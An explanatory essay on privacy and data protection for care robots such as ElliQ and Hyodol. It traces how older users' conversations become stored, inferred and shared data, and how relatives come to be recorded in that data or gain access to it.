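# Privacy and data protection when care robots store information about older people and their families

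## Care robots, the path of their data, and the basic terms

A care robot helps an older person through conversation, reminders, monitoring or physical tasks. Nearly all of that help depends on stored information. A robot cannot give a medication reminder without a list of medicines, and it cannot ask about yesterday's sore knee without a record of it. Over time, the robot's records include facts about the user's health, habits and mood, and about people who never chose to live with a robot, such as children, neighbours and paid carers. Privacy and data protection concern who collects those facts, who sees them, how long they are kept and what say the people described have in these decisions.

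### Kinds of care robot, and who pays for them

*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) divides care robots into two overlapping groups. Physically assistive robots fetch, carry or lift. Socially assistive robots help mainly through social interaction, either by connecting people with one another or by acting as a conversation partner. The care robots that have reached private homes in significant numbers are socially assistive.

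ElliQ is a tabletop companion made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, describes a device like a small lamp, with a swivelling head beside a touch screen, that starts conversations instead of waiting for a command as a smart speaker does. It gives medication reminders, suggests exercises and places video calls to relatives. Intuition Robotics sells it only in the United States, for people over 60 who spend most of the day alone, and does not intend it for people with severe cognitive impairment.

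ElliQ was in "thousands of homes" by October 2026, according to the Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026). The March announcement on PR Newswire (2026) gives the same figure, so the figure probably comes from ElliQ's maker. The Sealy Center, part of the University of Texas Medical Branch, is recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with the robot for about eight weeks, with support from a state-funded programme.

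A private buyer pays about $250 to enrol, plus a monthly subscription that starts at $40 according to Quiroz-Gutierrez and $60 according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*. Dor Skuler, the company's chief executive, said that most users get the robot through healthcare providers, ageing agencies and community programmes, as reported in *ElliQ earns Washington state Medicaid support for smart care* (Hernández Dalas, 2026). Agencies in New York, Florida, Michigan and other states have given it out free. In March 2026, Washington State began to cover it under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, for eligible people who receive long-term care at home. The state set no cap on numbers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington*.

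A common care robot in South Korea is the talking doll. Hyodol, a soft doll that acts like a grandchild, reminds its user to eat and take medicine, and uses ChatGPT to converse. Its maker, also called Hyodol, says about 14,500 are in use, according to Arab News' *In aging South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). That total includes dolls in nursing homes as well as those that individuals own or governments rent out, so fewer are in private homes. Welfare centres supply many of the Hyodol dolls, along with a rival doll, Chorong, and a small robot with a screen, Dasom. Local governments run most of these schemes separately, but the health ministry is preparing a national project, according to *Can AI robots replace family?* (2026).

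Mobile robots for physical work are still rare in homes. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes one, Hello Robot's wheeled Stretch 4, in the New Hampshire apartment of Brenda and Brian Marquis. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the pilot with funding from the National Institute on Aging, a US government research funder. Hello Robot builds Stretch robots to move around a home and handle objects, but much of this one's work is prompting. Several times a day, it rolls out of a hallway to lead Brian, who has dementia, through an exercise video or to remind him to eat lunch and drink water. A robot like this therefore needs many of the same facts as a talking lamp, and it also carries its sensors from room to room.

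Who pays for a care robot can affect who gets its data. Skuler told Fierce Healthcare that to win over insurers, the company had to show what ElliQ does for a health plan as well as for the older person, and that this meant "a lot of features". One is a running score that estimates how well the user copes with everyday tasks such as shopping. *Negotiating independence* (Oitzman and Demaitre, 2026) reports that the score can go to Medicaid or long-term care providers.

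According to *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), the company's developers discussed early on whether a carer who had paid for the robot should have any claim on its data. They settled on the principle that users control their own data and that sharing it requires their explicit permission. Skuler and a colleague co-wrote the paper, which analyses the company's own documents, so it is better evidence of what the company intends than of what happens in homes.

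### One sentence, from microphone to app

Suppose a user answers ElliQ's morning greeting with "my hip hurts and my son Daniel has lost his job". Intuition Robotics has published enough to trace most of the path her sentence takes, but parts of it remain guesswork.

The data's path begins at the microphone. Intuition Robotics states in its customer FAQ that an idle ElliQ listens only for its name and records nothing. When the robot starts the conversation, as it does here, the microphone stays on for a few seconds to catch an answer, and a ring of light shows on the robot's head. The microphone picks up the sentence during those seconds, and it would also pick up a remark from a visitor in the same room. At this stage the words exist only as sound in the device, and nobody can read them.

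Speech-recognition software then turns the sound into text. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) does not specify whether this happens in the robot or on a server, but it lists text, audio and video of conversations among the data the company may collect. ElliQ also does not work without Wi-Fi, so it is safest to assume that the recording can leave the home with the transcript. From this point on, the company and any outside supplier that does the transcription can read the sentence.

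A language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, writes the reply. ElliQ uses several, and Oitzman and Demaitre describe three layers of checks around them: the models' built-in filters, company software that intercepts medical advice and signs of a mental-health crisis, and a final set of fixed rules. The complaint about the hip might therefore get a scripted answer. If another company runs the model, it receives the text, often with some earlier conversation so that the reply makes sense. Its contract with the robot's maker determines what it may keep.

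To ask about the hip tomorrow, the robot has to store part of the user's sentence. According to Mannheim, Edan and colleagues (2026) in *Balancing personalization and privacy*, this holds for socially assistive robots in general, because without some storage there is no continuity, and users lose trust in what the robot can do. Robot memory consists of the stored transcripts, summaries, profile entries and search indexes that a robot uses to recall earlier interactions. The next section explains how it is built. The user's sentence could leave two entries, one about the user's hip and one about Daniel's job. It is hard to establish from outside whether ElliQ would keep both. According to *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, it is unclear how ElliQ learns from its users, because the software is proprietary, and the company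 updates it every three to four weeks. A company executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the user can ask ElliQ to forget a detail.

The data then goes to the company's servers, which are cloud storage provided by other firms. Under the privacy policy, hosting, database and analytics suppliers may access personal information as far as their work requires, and the company may disclose it in response to a subpoena or search warrant. According to the FAQ, however, "ElliQ is the only one that has access" to the information it collects. This conflicts with the policy, which deserves more weight because it is part of the terms that users accept. The company also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it encrypts user information and separates identifying details. Encrypting stored data protects it from a thief who copies the disks, but not from a company that holds the keys. Hyodol's chief executive told reporters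 that the firm uses voice recordings only internally, to train the doll's chatbot, which means that the recordings are still used after the conversation ends.

The data may finally be viewed on a screen by someone in the care network, meaning the relatives, paid carers, clinicians and welfare staff involved in an older person's care. For its ElliQ robot, Intuition Robotics gives one primary contact full access to the caregiver app, and other relatives and trusted contacts can join by invitation to communicate with the user. The Robot Report's *Intuition Robotics launches ElliQ Caregiver Solution for remote home care* (2025) lists the app's features as tracking of health and activity, care goals for the robot to promote, and alerts about significant changes. Health organisations have a separate tool, the ElliQ Care Center, which Intuition Robotics' *Turning trusted relationships into better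 health support* advertises as real-time reporting on members' wellbeing. In South Korea, welfare workers can receive Hyodol recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain if the user has consented beforehand.

With the user's explicit consent, ElliQ updates the primary contact about pain, such as the sore hip. Daniel's unemployment has no obvious place on either screen, though it could show up indirectly if his mother starts to sleep badly and the software reports the change. If Daniel is the primary contact, he would read about his mother's hip on his phone without learning that a company's server holds a note of his unemployment.

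### The legal vocabulary

The terms in the table come from European law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018. ElliQ is used here as an example to illustrate them, although it is not sold in Europe and American law uses some different terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person | The note that Daniel has lost his job |
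| Special category data | Personal data that European law protects more strictly, including data on health, beliefs and sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone | The note that the user's hip hurts |
| Data subject | The person whom the data is about, whether or not that person uses the robot | The user for the hip, Daniel for the job |
| Controller | The person or body that decides why and how to process personal data | Intuition Robotics, when it decides to use conversations to improve its service |
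| Processor | A body that processes personal data on a controller's behalf | The cloud host that stores the conversations |
| Retention period | How long an organisation keeps data before deleting it or making it anonymous | At least six years after the user leaves the service, under the ElliQ policy |

One spoken sentence has thus produced data about two people, with a different level of protection for each. Employment is not on the European list of special categories, so the fact that Daniel lost his job gets ordinary protection. If his mother had added that he lost it because of his depression, the robot would hold health data about a man who may never have spoken to it. A recording of her voice is personal data, and it becomes special category data when software analyses the voice to identify the speaker.

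Whether an organisation is a controller or a processor depends on the decisions it makes about the data, not on whether it owns the hardware. A city that hands out dolls and chooses which reports its welfare workers see may be a controller alongside the manufacturer. Suppliers can be controllers too. Intuition Robotics says in its policy that some vendors also use information for their own internal purposes, and under the GDPR a vendor that does this is a controller for that use.

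### Privacy is wider than data protection

Data protection is a set of legal duties about information. Privacy covers more, and a robot can disturb it without storing anything. *Privacy Beyond Data* (Grabler and Köszegi, 2025) reviews research on robots in elderly care from 2010 to mid-2023. It builds on communication scholar Judee Burgoon's distinction between physical, psychological, social and informational privacy. Tian et al. (2024) used the same four categories to sort sixty interviews with older people and carers in German-speaking Switzerland.

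Physical privacy is control over who or what comes near one's body and into one's rooms. A robot that enters a room affects physical privacy regardless of what it records. Psychological privacy protects thoughts and feelings from intrusion and pressure. In one scripted greeting, the Hyodol doll tells a returning user that it waited all day and would like to come along next time. This greeting appeals to a lonely person's feelings without needing any data.

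Social privacy is the freedom to decide when to have company. *Rethinking privacy in the age of social robots* treats the occasional need to withdraw from others as central to privacy, and a companion robot that simulates human contact in the home can make withdrawing harder. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old ElliQ user who likes the device, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while.

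Informational privacy is control over who learns what about oneself. Grabler and Köszegi found that current design practice concentrates on this kind of privacy, and *How Social Robots Affect Privacy* describes the same focus in research on social robots generally. This matters because a safeguard for one kind of privacy may not protect another. A robot that erased every transcript at midnight would do much to protect informational privacy, but it could still intrude on its user during meals. Grabler and Köszegi therefore match different safeguards to different concerns and propose adding these pairings to existing privacy impact assessments, the reviews that organisations conduct before introducing a risky technology.

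Robots can seem less intrusive than human carers or other devices. Leineweber and colleagues report the argument that a machine with no personal interest in what it sees may intrude less than a human carer, who has to enter private situations to do the job. Tian et al.'s interviewees worried more about wearable devices and sensors around the home than about robots. However, these answers reflect unease rather than the amount of data collected, and a talking robot may cause less unease than a motion sensor while collecting more data.

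What follows concerns mainly informational privacy, the kind that data-protection law addresses most directly.

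## What a care robot stores and infers about its user

In the earlier example, ElliQ stored details about the user's hip and her son's job because she talked about them. A care robot also collects information that nobody tells it, and its software can draw conclusions from both kinds of information. Users have less control over what it collects and infers this way. A user can decide not to mention an illness, but she cannot easily keep a microphone from picking up her cough, and she may never find out that software has scored her mood.

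### Given, observed and inferred data

Given data is what someone tells the robot or enters at registration. Intuition Robotics requires new ElliQ users to provide their name, address, date of birth, gender, family members, living situation and certain health conditions. With the user's explicit consent, a relative or doctor can also supply details of the user's treatments and medicines.

Observed data comes from sensors and logs. It includes the user's voice and face, the times she walks past the robot, how long she takes to answer and, on a mobile robot, a map of her rooms. Inferred data consists of conclusions a system draws about a person from other data, such as low mood from speech.

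Many records are hard to classify as given, observed or inferred. If the robot asks how the user slept, her answer is given data. Movement near the robot at three in the morning is observed data, and "sleeping worse than last month" is an inference that could rest on either. A medicines list is given data, but donepezil on the list points to Alzheimer's disease, so a robot can hold a diagnosis that nobody stated. The ElliQ Health brochure, aimed at healthcare organisations, advertises conversational versions of the PHQ-2 and GAD-2, two-question screening tests for depression and anxiety. The software turns the user's answers into a score. If the questions come up during a chat, she may not realise that she has taken a test.

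A care robot can infer health data from a missed greeting. Suppose a robot says good morning at eight every day and its user usually answers within a minute, but one Tuesday it detects no reply and no movement. Intuition Robotics advertises that ElliQ highlights deviations from a user's baseline behaviour, and such a baseline is already an inference from earlier mornings. If the system records "no reply at 8:00", that is an observation, but "possibly unwell" is inferred health data (its legal status is covered under European law below), and that entry exists even if the user was at the hairdresser's.

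It is reasonable to infer illness from so little evidence because a missed fall may leave someone on the floor for hours, while a false alarm only means that a relative makes an unnecessary phone call. A system could still raise the alarm and then correct the entry once it learns that the user was out. If it leaves "possibly unwell" in the record, a few trips to the hairdresser could later look like a decline in health.

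### What developers say their robots collect

Mannheim and colleagues invited 28 people who build and study socially assistive robots for older people, and interviewed 18 of them. Half of those interviewed were academic researchers and half were from industry, and 15 had technical backgrounds. The interviews covered what data the robots use, how older people had reacted to data collection, and whether older people had any part in designing that collection.

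The interviewees named 41 types of data, which the researchers grouped into nine categories. Video recording and users' acceptance or rejection of the robot came up most often, with ten mentions each. Facial expression or recognition had nine mentions, social and personal information shared by users had eight, and trust and interactions had six each. In Mannheim and colleagues' table, data about identifying users and engaging with them account for 86 of 131 mentions, or 65.6%, though they describe this figure as a share of data types.

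The figure of 41 data types is a poor guide to what any one robot stores. Three of the types are research interviews, observations and questionnaires, and others, such as trust and willingness to use the robot, are mainly things a research team measures during a trial. But a single type can contain many variables. "Health variables" covers blood pressure, weight and medicines, each of which can have daily trends and thresholds. Mannheim and colleagues think there could be hundreds of separate strands of data.

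Individual accounts varied widely. One product manager described a robot that saved every conversation with its time, the user's weight, sleep and meals, and a son's name, phone number and address. A chief executive named no data types even when the interviewer prompted him, and stressed that his robots collect data only with informed consent and store it only locally.

The interviewees described an "all or nothing" choice between accepting the robot with its whole data policy and doing without it. The product manager said his robot had no setting for switching off particular kinds of data collection. His company had made a plastic cover for the camera, and he had used the cover at home, but he supposed that anyone who brings a robot with cameras into the house probably cares less about privacy. Another interviewee said that people who objected to some of the collection were not good candidates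 for the product.

Other evidence counts against that supposition. One of the researchers in the same study recalled that a group of older visitors at first refused to let any data leave the robot, but changed their minds once they understood that they could choose which data went to whom. In *Rules for Robots*, Xi and Oehlberg (2026) worked with six older adults over five sessions in the participants' homes and found that they wanted an active role in setting a robot's privacy rules. This evidence comes directly from older adults, but six volunteers cannot show how common the wish is.

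Mannheim and colleagues then sort robots by two design choices, whether the robot stores personal data and whether it connects to the internet.

| | Works offline | Connects online |
|---|---|---|
| Stores no personal data | Cannot recognise the user or carry anything over to the next session | Offers more varied interaction, but still only within one session; the risk depends on what it sends |
| Stores personal data | Can personalise within a controlled setting such as a laboratory; the risk depends on who has access to the robot | Can recognise the user and personalise continuously in several settings; raises the most serious privacy, legal and ethical concerns |

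The study calls the underlying tension the "personalization-data-storing paradox" because the measures that protect privacy also remove much of what makes a social robot worth having. It also calls this a trade-off, which is more accurate, and the terms of the trade-off can change. ElliQ belongs in the bottom right-hand box. One company director in the study designs his robots to work entirely offline, but a buyer can move them to another box by connecting them.

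The study's main limitation is that it relies on what developers say, without measuring the data leaving a robot. The sample was small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts, and some answers seemed defensive to the researchers. A chief executive's statement that data stays on the robot is evidence of how he intends it to work, but only an inspection of the robot's storage and network traffic could confirm it.

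### What ElliQ's privacy policy adds

A privacy policy is a different kind of evidence because it states what a company may collect from paying customers. The latest public version of ElliQ's policy appears to be the one dated June 11, 2025. The table compares that policy's entries with the nine categories from the interviews.

| Category in the interviews | Types | Mentions | Examples | Nearest entries in ElliQ's policy |
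|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital engagement and interaction | 9 | 21 | Interactions, usage data | Usage logs, length of interactions, response time |
| Acceptance | 5 | 20 | Acceptance or rejection, trust | Feedback, questions and complaints |
| Face recognition and visual | 3 | 20 | Video, facial expression or recognition | Video of interactions; face recognition not named |
| Positioning, monitoring and movement | 6 | 17 | Monitoring, distance, mapping | Location; presence near the robot |
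| Social network and emotional | 4 | 14 | Personal information, emotions | Family members and their contact details; emotions not named |
| Research | 3 | 13 | Questionnaires, interviews | None |
| Health | 6 | 12 | Sleep, eating, health variables | Diagnoses, test results, prescriptions, sleep, food and water intake |
| Language, communication and audio | 3 | 8 | Voice, choice of words | Text and audio of interactions |
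| Activities and games | 2 | 6 | Functions used, level reached in a game | Usage logs |

The policy also covers billing details, Wi-Fi credentials and data from other services that the user links to the robot, none of which the interviewees named. ElliQ cannot access other financial data even at the user's request, according to Berlinger and colleagues, although a user can still tell it about an unpaid bill.

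The policy divides data by source, and it treats whatever the user makes available to the camera and microphone as information she provides "voluntarily and actively". By that reasoning, a tremor in her voice could count as information she provided voluntarily. The policy places inferences under automatic collection, which includes anything "derived, learned, or detected" from use of the robot. That phrase is broad enough to cover a mood estimate or a score for daily living, but a user could read the whole policy without learning that either exists.

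Such inferences are now a selling point. In January 2026, Oitzman and Demaitre reported that ElliQ could calculate its score for everyday tasks from a chat about a trip to the market. It could also use its camera to assess balance and the risk of falls, and could alert clinicians and relatives to shifts in sleep, mood and activity. The company compares this alert feature to a car's "check engine light". The brochure also lists "communication cues" among the early signs but does not define them.

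The ElliQ customer FAQ is out of date. It states that, apart from video calls and selfies, the cameras record nothing and serve as a motion detector. A camera that assesses balance does more than detect motion, even if it keeps no video. The FAQ also attributes personalisation to "anonymized metadata". But data that changes what a particular user hears has to be linked to her in some way, and the company's own policy treats data linked to personal information as personal.

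### How robot memory works

The language model that writes a robot's replies retains nothing from one conversation to the next. To provide continuity, other software saves text and later returns the relevant parts to the model.

Suppose a user says on Monday, "My sister Joan's funeral is on Friday and I can't face the train." Speech recognition produces a transcript. A language model can then extract the facts worth keeping: Joan has died, the funeral is on Friday, and the user dreads the train. It may also summarise the whole conversation. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) simulates up to 80 sessions between a user and an assistant. After each session, a language model adds a summary to its memory, and after every fifth session it also infers personal attributes of the user. A robot that already has a language model can therefore draw inferences with a further instruction and no extra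 sensor.

The home robot system in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) keeps lasting facts and preferences in curated files and each day's events in dated notes. During a conversation, it searches for relevant entries and reads only those.

That search usually relies on an index of embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that software computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If the user says on Thursday that she is worried about the journey, the search can find Monday's entry about the train even though the two sentences have hardly any words in common. The software then adds that entry to the model's instructions, and the robot can ask whether someone might drive her.

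One sentence can leave four traces: a transcript, an extracted fact, a line in a summary and an index entry. Removing one may not remove the others, which complicates deletion, as discussed later. According to Intuition Robotics, as reported by The Robot Report, the current ElliQ 3 classifies and remembers information from both scripted and open conversations, but the company has not published which layers it keeps. In *Building responsible AI*, Intuition Robotics promises to link information to the person it belongs to and to help keep each person's memories separate. To do that when a visitor joins in, a robot needs a way to identify the speaker.

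### The memory of the robot head Kim

In *Not Forgotten*, Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026) gave a research robot, a humanoid head called Kim, an episodic memory (a memory of particular past interactions). As Kim's software stores a piece of conversation, a language model rates the speaker's emotional state for valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited), each on a scale from −1 to +1. Emotional intensity is the distance from neutral, √(valence² + arousal²).

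To choose what to recall, the software first finds the entries closest in meaning to what the user has just said, three times as many as it needs. It then ranks them:

score = 50 × similarity + strength

strength = (3 × newness + 2 × ln(1 + retrievals) + 1.5 × recency) × (1 + 0.5 × intensity)

Newness falls from 1 to 0 over the ten days after an entry is made, and recency falls from 1 to 0 over the twenty days after its last retrieval. For example, an entry about Joan's funeral might be four days old and have been retrieved twice, most recently yesterday. With a valence of −0.8 and an arousal of −0.6, it has an intensity of 1 and a strength of about 8.1. An emotionally neutral entry with the same history would have a strength of 5.4. This difference of 2.7 points has the same effect as a difference of only about 0.05 in similarity, so emotion usually changes which entry is retrieved only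 when the entries are almost equally relevant.

The software attaches an estimate of the speaker's feelings to everything it stores, so inferred data accumulates without anyone asking for it. Old entries lose strength over time, but the formula does not delete them.

Kim also doesn't fit neatly into the four-way typology. It stores its memory in a local database, but its software sends text to OpenAI to compute the embeddings and again to write the reply. Data stored in the robot can therefore still pass through a company's servers every time someone speaks.

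Aschenbrenner and colleagues tested how people respond when a robot, Kim, remembers things about them. Participants, mostly students at Stuttgart Media University, first gave six personal details: their name, comfort food, current hobby, morning drink, dream destination and a kind of music they disliked. The researchers entered the answers into Kim's memory by hand. A week later, each participant watched two videos, in random order, of Kim responding to the same six prompts. For example, Kim suggested ordering pizza in one video, while in the other it might suggest ramen and add that the participant had called it a favourite. Forty-three people completed both stages and rated the robot from 1 to 7 on 16 adjectives.

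Memory raised the average rating for sociability from 3.77 to 4.40, a medium-to-large effect. Ratings for "trustworthy" rose from 3.21 to 4.09, and those for "warm" rose from 3.07 to 3.91. Ratings for disturbance barely changed, from 4.22 to 4.23. Overall, 27 people preferred the version with memory and 16 preferred the one without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Aschenbrenner and colleagues' evidence does not establish their conclusion that this kind of recall caused no privacy-related discomfort. Their disturbance scale measured whether participants found Kim creepy, scary, uncanny or weird, and included no question about privacy. Participants also found Kim somewhat creepy in both versions. The remembered facts were harmless, and participants had supplied them a week earlier. The researchers accept that people might react differently if a robot unexpectedly recalled something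 sensitive. An 80-year-old whose robot brings up her incontinence while her neighbour is visiting might feel discomfort that a student watching a robot mention ramen would not. The study supports a smaller claim, that a few remembered preferences make a robot seem warmer and more trustworthy, which could itself lead a user to tell it more.

### One week of entries

How sensitive a robot's memory is depends largely on what its entries reveal when combined. Ruth, the user in this invented one-week example, is 82 and lives alone with a tabletop robot.

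| Day | Entry | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Starts a new water tablet, taken at teatime; tells a story about a neighbour's dog | Given |
| Tuesday | Asks twice before noon what day it is | Observed |
| Wednesday | Says she is too tired for her card club, which meets every week from two to four | Given |
| Thursday | Movement near the robot at 2:40 and 3:55 a.m. | Observed |
| Friday | Asks for a reminder to ring the electricity company about an unpaid bill | Given |
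| Saturday | Tells the story about the dog again | Observed, by comparison with Monday |
| Sunday | Video call with her daughter lasts 4 minutes, against a usual 25 | Observed, by comparison with earlier calls |

A care robot's entries from one week can together suggest early dementia, even if none would worry anyone much alone. For example, the robot might record that its user confused dates, repeated a story, neglected a bill and withdrew from company. Retired people lose track of the day, and most people repeat a good story, but software built to detect decline could well flag the week.

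The same entries also fit a more ordinary explanation. A water tablet taken late in the day can get a person up at night, and broken sleep could account for the tiredness, the confusion over dates and the short phone call. Ruth's doctor could test this by moving the tablet to the morning. A relative who received only the alert would not know there was another explanation to test.

The week's data also reveals things that Ruth did not tell the robot. Her home is normally empty on Wednesday afternoons, which would interest a burglar. She may be short of money and a little confused, which would interest a fraudster. She may also be hiding her difficulties from her daughter. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes the same general risk with chatbots, where separate disclosures can combine to reveal things that users do not expect. HRI Value Compass' *Privacy*, which draws on a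 literature review and expert focus groups, calls this profiling. Experts in the focus groups worried that data from care homes might reach insurers.

Ruth could delete single entries without controlling what the robot had inferred from them. Intuition Robotics told Quiroz-Gutierrez that ElliQ users can ask the robot to forget a detail or ask the company to delete their data. If Ruth's robot deleted the entry about the electricity bill on Saturday, an assessment made on Friday night would remain unless the software kept track of which entries it was based on.

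### Does personalisation require storage?

The "all or nothing" offer rests on an argument that developers seldom spell out. In full, it runs:

1. A care robot has to personalise its help to be useful.
2. To personalise, it needs information about the user from earlier interactions.
3. It has to store that information between interactions.
4. Storing it means that a company holds a broad record of the user's life on its servers.

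It would follow that anyone who wants a useful robot must let a company hold such a record.

Some functions, such as medication reminders, need to be personalised. Quizzes and exercise videos need little personalisation because they work even if the robot doesn't know the user. In *M2HRI* (2026), an experiment with robots driven by language models, long-term memory clearly improved recall and the robots' awareness of users' preferences. It had less effect on how natural the interaction felt, and robots without it came across as impersonal rather than broken. Being impersonal may still be a serious failing in a companion. Anthony Niemiec, who has lived with ElliQ for about four years, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he appreciates that it remembers details about him.

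Personalising requires earlier information almost by definition, but how much and what kind is an open question. Six facts, none about health or family, were enough to make Kim seem warmer. In care homes, *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) found residents willing to let a robot use their hobbies and former jobs for small talk. All the relatives in the study disliked giving the robot information about the family. Private homes may differ, but the result suggests that people judge a robot's memory by its subject matter, and an all-or-nothing setting doesn't let them choose on that basis.

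The argument is strongest for storage between sessions. A user could repeat her preferences every morning, but this would defeat the purpose, especially for someone whose memory is failing. Even so, a robot need not store much. It could keep a file of lasting facts and discard its daily notes. One of Mannheim and colleagues' interviewees made a stronger claim, that a robot without face recognition cannot be a social robot at all. If the FAQ is right about the cameras, ElliQ is a counterexample, since it keeps people company without recognising their faces.

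Extensive storage is easier to justify for monitoring than for conversation, because nobody can detect a gradual change without a record of how things were before. A robot that had deleted Monday's conversation would not recognize that Ruth was repeating a story from that day, and detecting a decline over six months takes six months of data. A user who wants company and reminders therefore needs to share far less data than one who wants early warning of dementia, and a robot that offers both could ask her separately about each.

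A care robot can store information about its user without sending it to a company's servers. The director who designs robots to work offline runs speech and face recognition on the robot itself. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) presents a companion with long-term memory for edge devices, which process data where it is collected. To keep the information local, the model that writes the replies has to run locally along with the database, as Kim's traffic with OpenAI illustrates.

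## Family members as people recorded and as people with access

In the invented example of Ruth's week, her daughter appears only in the record of a video call that lasted four minutes instead of 25. That entry is about the daughter as well as Ruth, and the daughter is also the person most likely to get an alert if the software flags the week as worrying. Care robots record information about relatives, who usually have no say over the record. The robots also share information about the older person with relatives, who may learn more than that person meant to tell them.

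### How relatives get into the record

Users enter some of their relatives' details at set-up. To call or message a relative through ElliQ, the user adds them as a contact, and Intuition Robotics advises having their full name and phone number ready. ElliQ then offers to send the relative instructions, so relatives added this way will probably find out that the robot has their number. Relatives can also send photographs themselves, according to Intuition Robotics' *What can I do as an ElliQ contact?*, and ElliQ shows these on its screen like a digital picture frame. The photographs may include other people, such as the guests at a birthday party.

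Companion robots can collect a lot of information about relatives from the stories older people tell them. For *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze (2024) held four workshops at their university in Stockholm with 28 Swedish speakers aged 66 to 86. After a researcher talked for two minutes with Furhat, a robot head that used a language model, groups of six to eight discussed everyday scenes, such as coming home from a family visit. Participants wanted a companion robot to learn their relatives' names and ages, where they lived and what they did for a living. One man imagined telling the robot that he was going to see his brother in hospital so that it could ask afterwards how the brother was, which would mean storing information about the brother's illness.

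These wishes are about an imagined robot. The participants had not talked to Furhat themselves before the discussion, and when they asked whether it could do something, the researchers said yes. Most of them (22) lived with a partner, unlike the people Intuition Robotics makes ElliQ for. Still, family would probably be a hard subject for a companion robot to avoid, since people talk about it so much.

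A robot can also record visitors' voices and faces. One scene showed friends playing cards while the robot sat on the table. Participants wanted it to stay quiet but follow the conversation, so that its owner could discuss the evening with it later. One man wanted to reflect on what his friends had said and "perhaps vent about jealousy". The participants quoted on this point described the benefits to the owner without mentioning what the guests might want. ElliQ is not meant to listen in like this, but it may pick up a guest's voice in the seconds after it asks a question.

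### No contract and often no knowledge

Intuition Robotics addresses its privacy policy to the "User", meaning anyone who uses or accesses ElliQ. The older person accepts the policy before using the robot for the first time. Her son Daniel, from the earlier example, never accepts it, although the robot may have stored a note that he lost his job.

Under the policy, anyone who interacts with ElliQ, including a visitor, agrees to its terms, which cover the collection of certain health information. Read literally, this means that a grandson who answers the robot's "good morning" has agreed to terms he has never seen. If he talks only to his grandmother, he hasn't agreed to the terms, but the microphone may still pick him up. The section on European data-protection law below covers what rights he and his grandmother have in Europe and whether the law's exemption for purely household activities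 applies.

Visitors can see the robot, but a relative whom the older person only talks about may live abroad and not know it exists. Telling him would be difficult because the company may not have his address, and a message saying "your mother has told us about your divorce" would expose her private conversation. The same problem arises if he asks for a copy of the robot's data about him, because much of it would be things his mother said in confidence.

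The record also contains only one side of each story. Suppose a woman whose memory is failing tells her robot that her son has been taking money from her purse. She may be right, or she may have forgotten where she put the money. The son cannot correct an entry he doesn't know about, and if a summary reaches a welfare worker, he may have to respond to the accusation.

People have always discussed their relatives with friends and neighbours without asking permission, and a rule against it would leave a lonely person with little to say. But a neighbour forgets most of what she hears, while a robot can keep a searchable file on a company's servers. There is therefore a stronger case for limiting what happens to a story after the user tells it than for stopping her from telling it. Stopping her would take away much of the companionship and protect her relatives only a little.

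### What relatives and care staff object to

The most direct evidence about relatives' own views comes from a nursing home. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel studied a planned robot that would fetch residents from their rooms and walk with them to therapy. The participants were five residents, eight care workers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In 30- to 45-minute interviews, people described what mattered to them at each step of the robot's job and chose the three most important values from 14 cards. Two focus groups followed, and the residents' group watched demonstrations with a real robot.

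As mentioned earlier, all the relatives disliked giving the robot family information, but there were only three of them. One explained that talk about relatives "could be misinterpreted under certain circumstances" and that the robot should stick to trivial subjects that could not hurt anyone. Zhong and Schmiedel conclude that relatives wanted to protect their own informational privacy, but the quotation fits at least as well with a worry that the robot would be tactless. If relatives object to the robot having the information, the remedy is not to store it, whereas if they fear a clumsy remark, the robot could store a grandchild's name and wait for the resident to bring him up.

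Care workers were more concerned with where the conversation took place. One said that family and health should not be discussed in the hallway, because it is a public setting, but did not object to the same conversation in the resident's own room. A similar problem arises in a private home when a neighbour is in the kitchen.

A bystander was willing to give the robot information about herself, but would find it irritating if someone else had entered her address without her having given it. This could easily happen in a private home, where a daughter may set up the robot and record her mother's heart attack in the profile before her mother first uses it.

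### What relatives receive

What a relative can learn about an ElliQ user depends on the relative's role. Ordinary contacts can exchange messages and photographs with her and make video calls, and she can send them recorded memories. The primary contact also gets updates, such as how she slept or how she is feeling. Intuition Robotics promotes the caregiver app as a tool for remote monitoring and medication management. During a video call, a relative may also notice things such as a bruise on her arm or a pile of unopened post behind her.

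Relatives can also influence what the robot asks. The ElliQ brochure for healthcare organisations lists families, clinicians and the older adult among those who may set its health goals, which include daily check-ins on pain, sleep and mood. According to Berlinger and colleagues, when a carer suggests a goal, ElliQ first presents it to the user and promotes it only if she agrees, but health professionals connected to the robot set some goals themselves, such as medication instructions. A user can agree to a question without agreeing to pass on her answer. For example, she may be glad that ElliQ asks about her mood each morning and not realise that her daughter suggested the question to find out the answer.

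Intuition Robotics' documents conflict on when it needs the user's permission to share her information. In its FAQ, the company promises to share information with relatives or carers "only if you explicitly instruct your ElliQ to do so", which matches the principle of explicit permission in its code of ethics. But an annex to its privacy policy says the company may disclose health information without the user's prior authorisation in some cases, including to people involved in her care. These people can be family members, other relatives, close friends "or any other person you identify as a designated point of contact". The information must be directly relevant to that person's involvement in her care or in paying for it.

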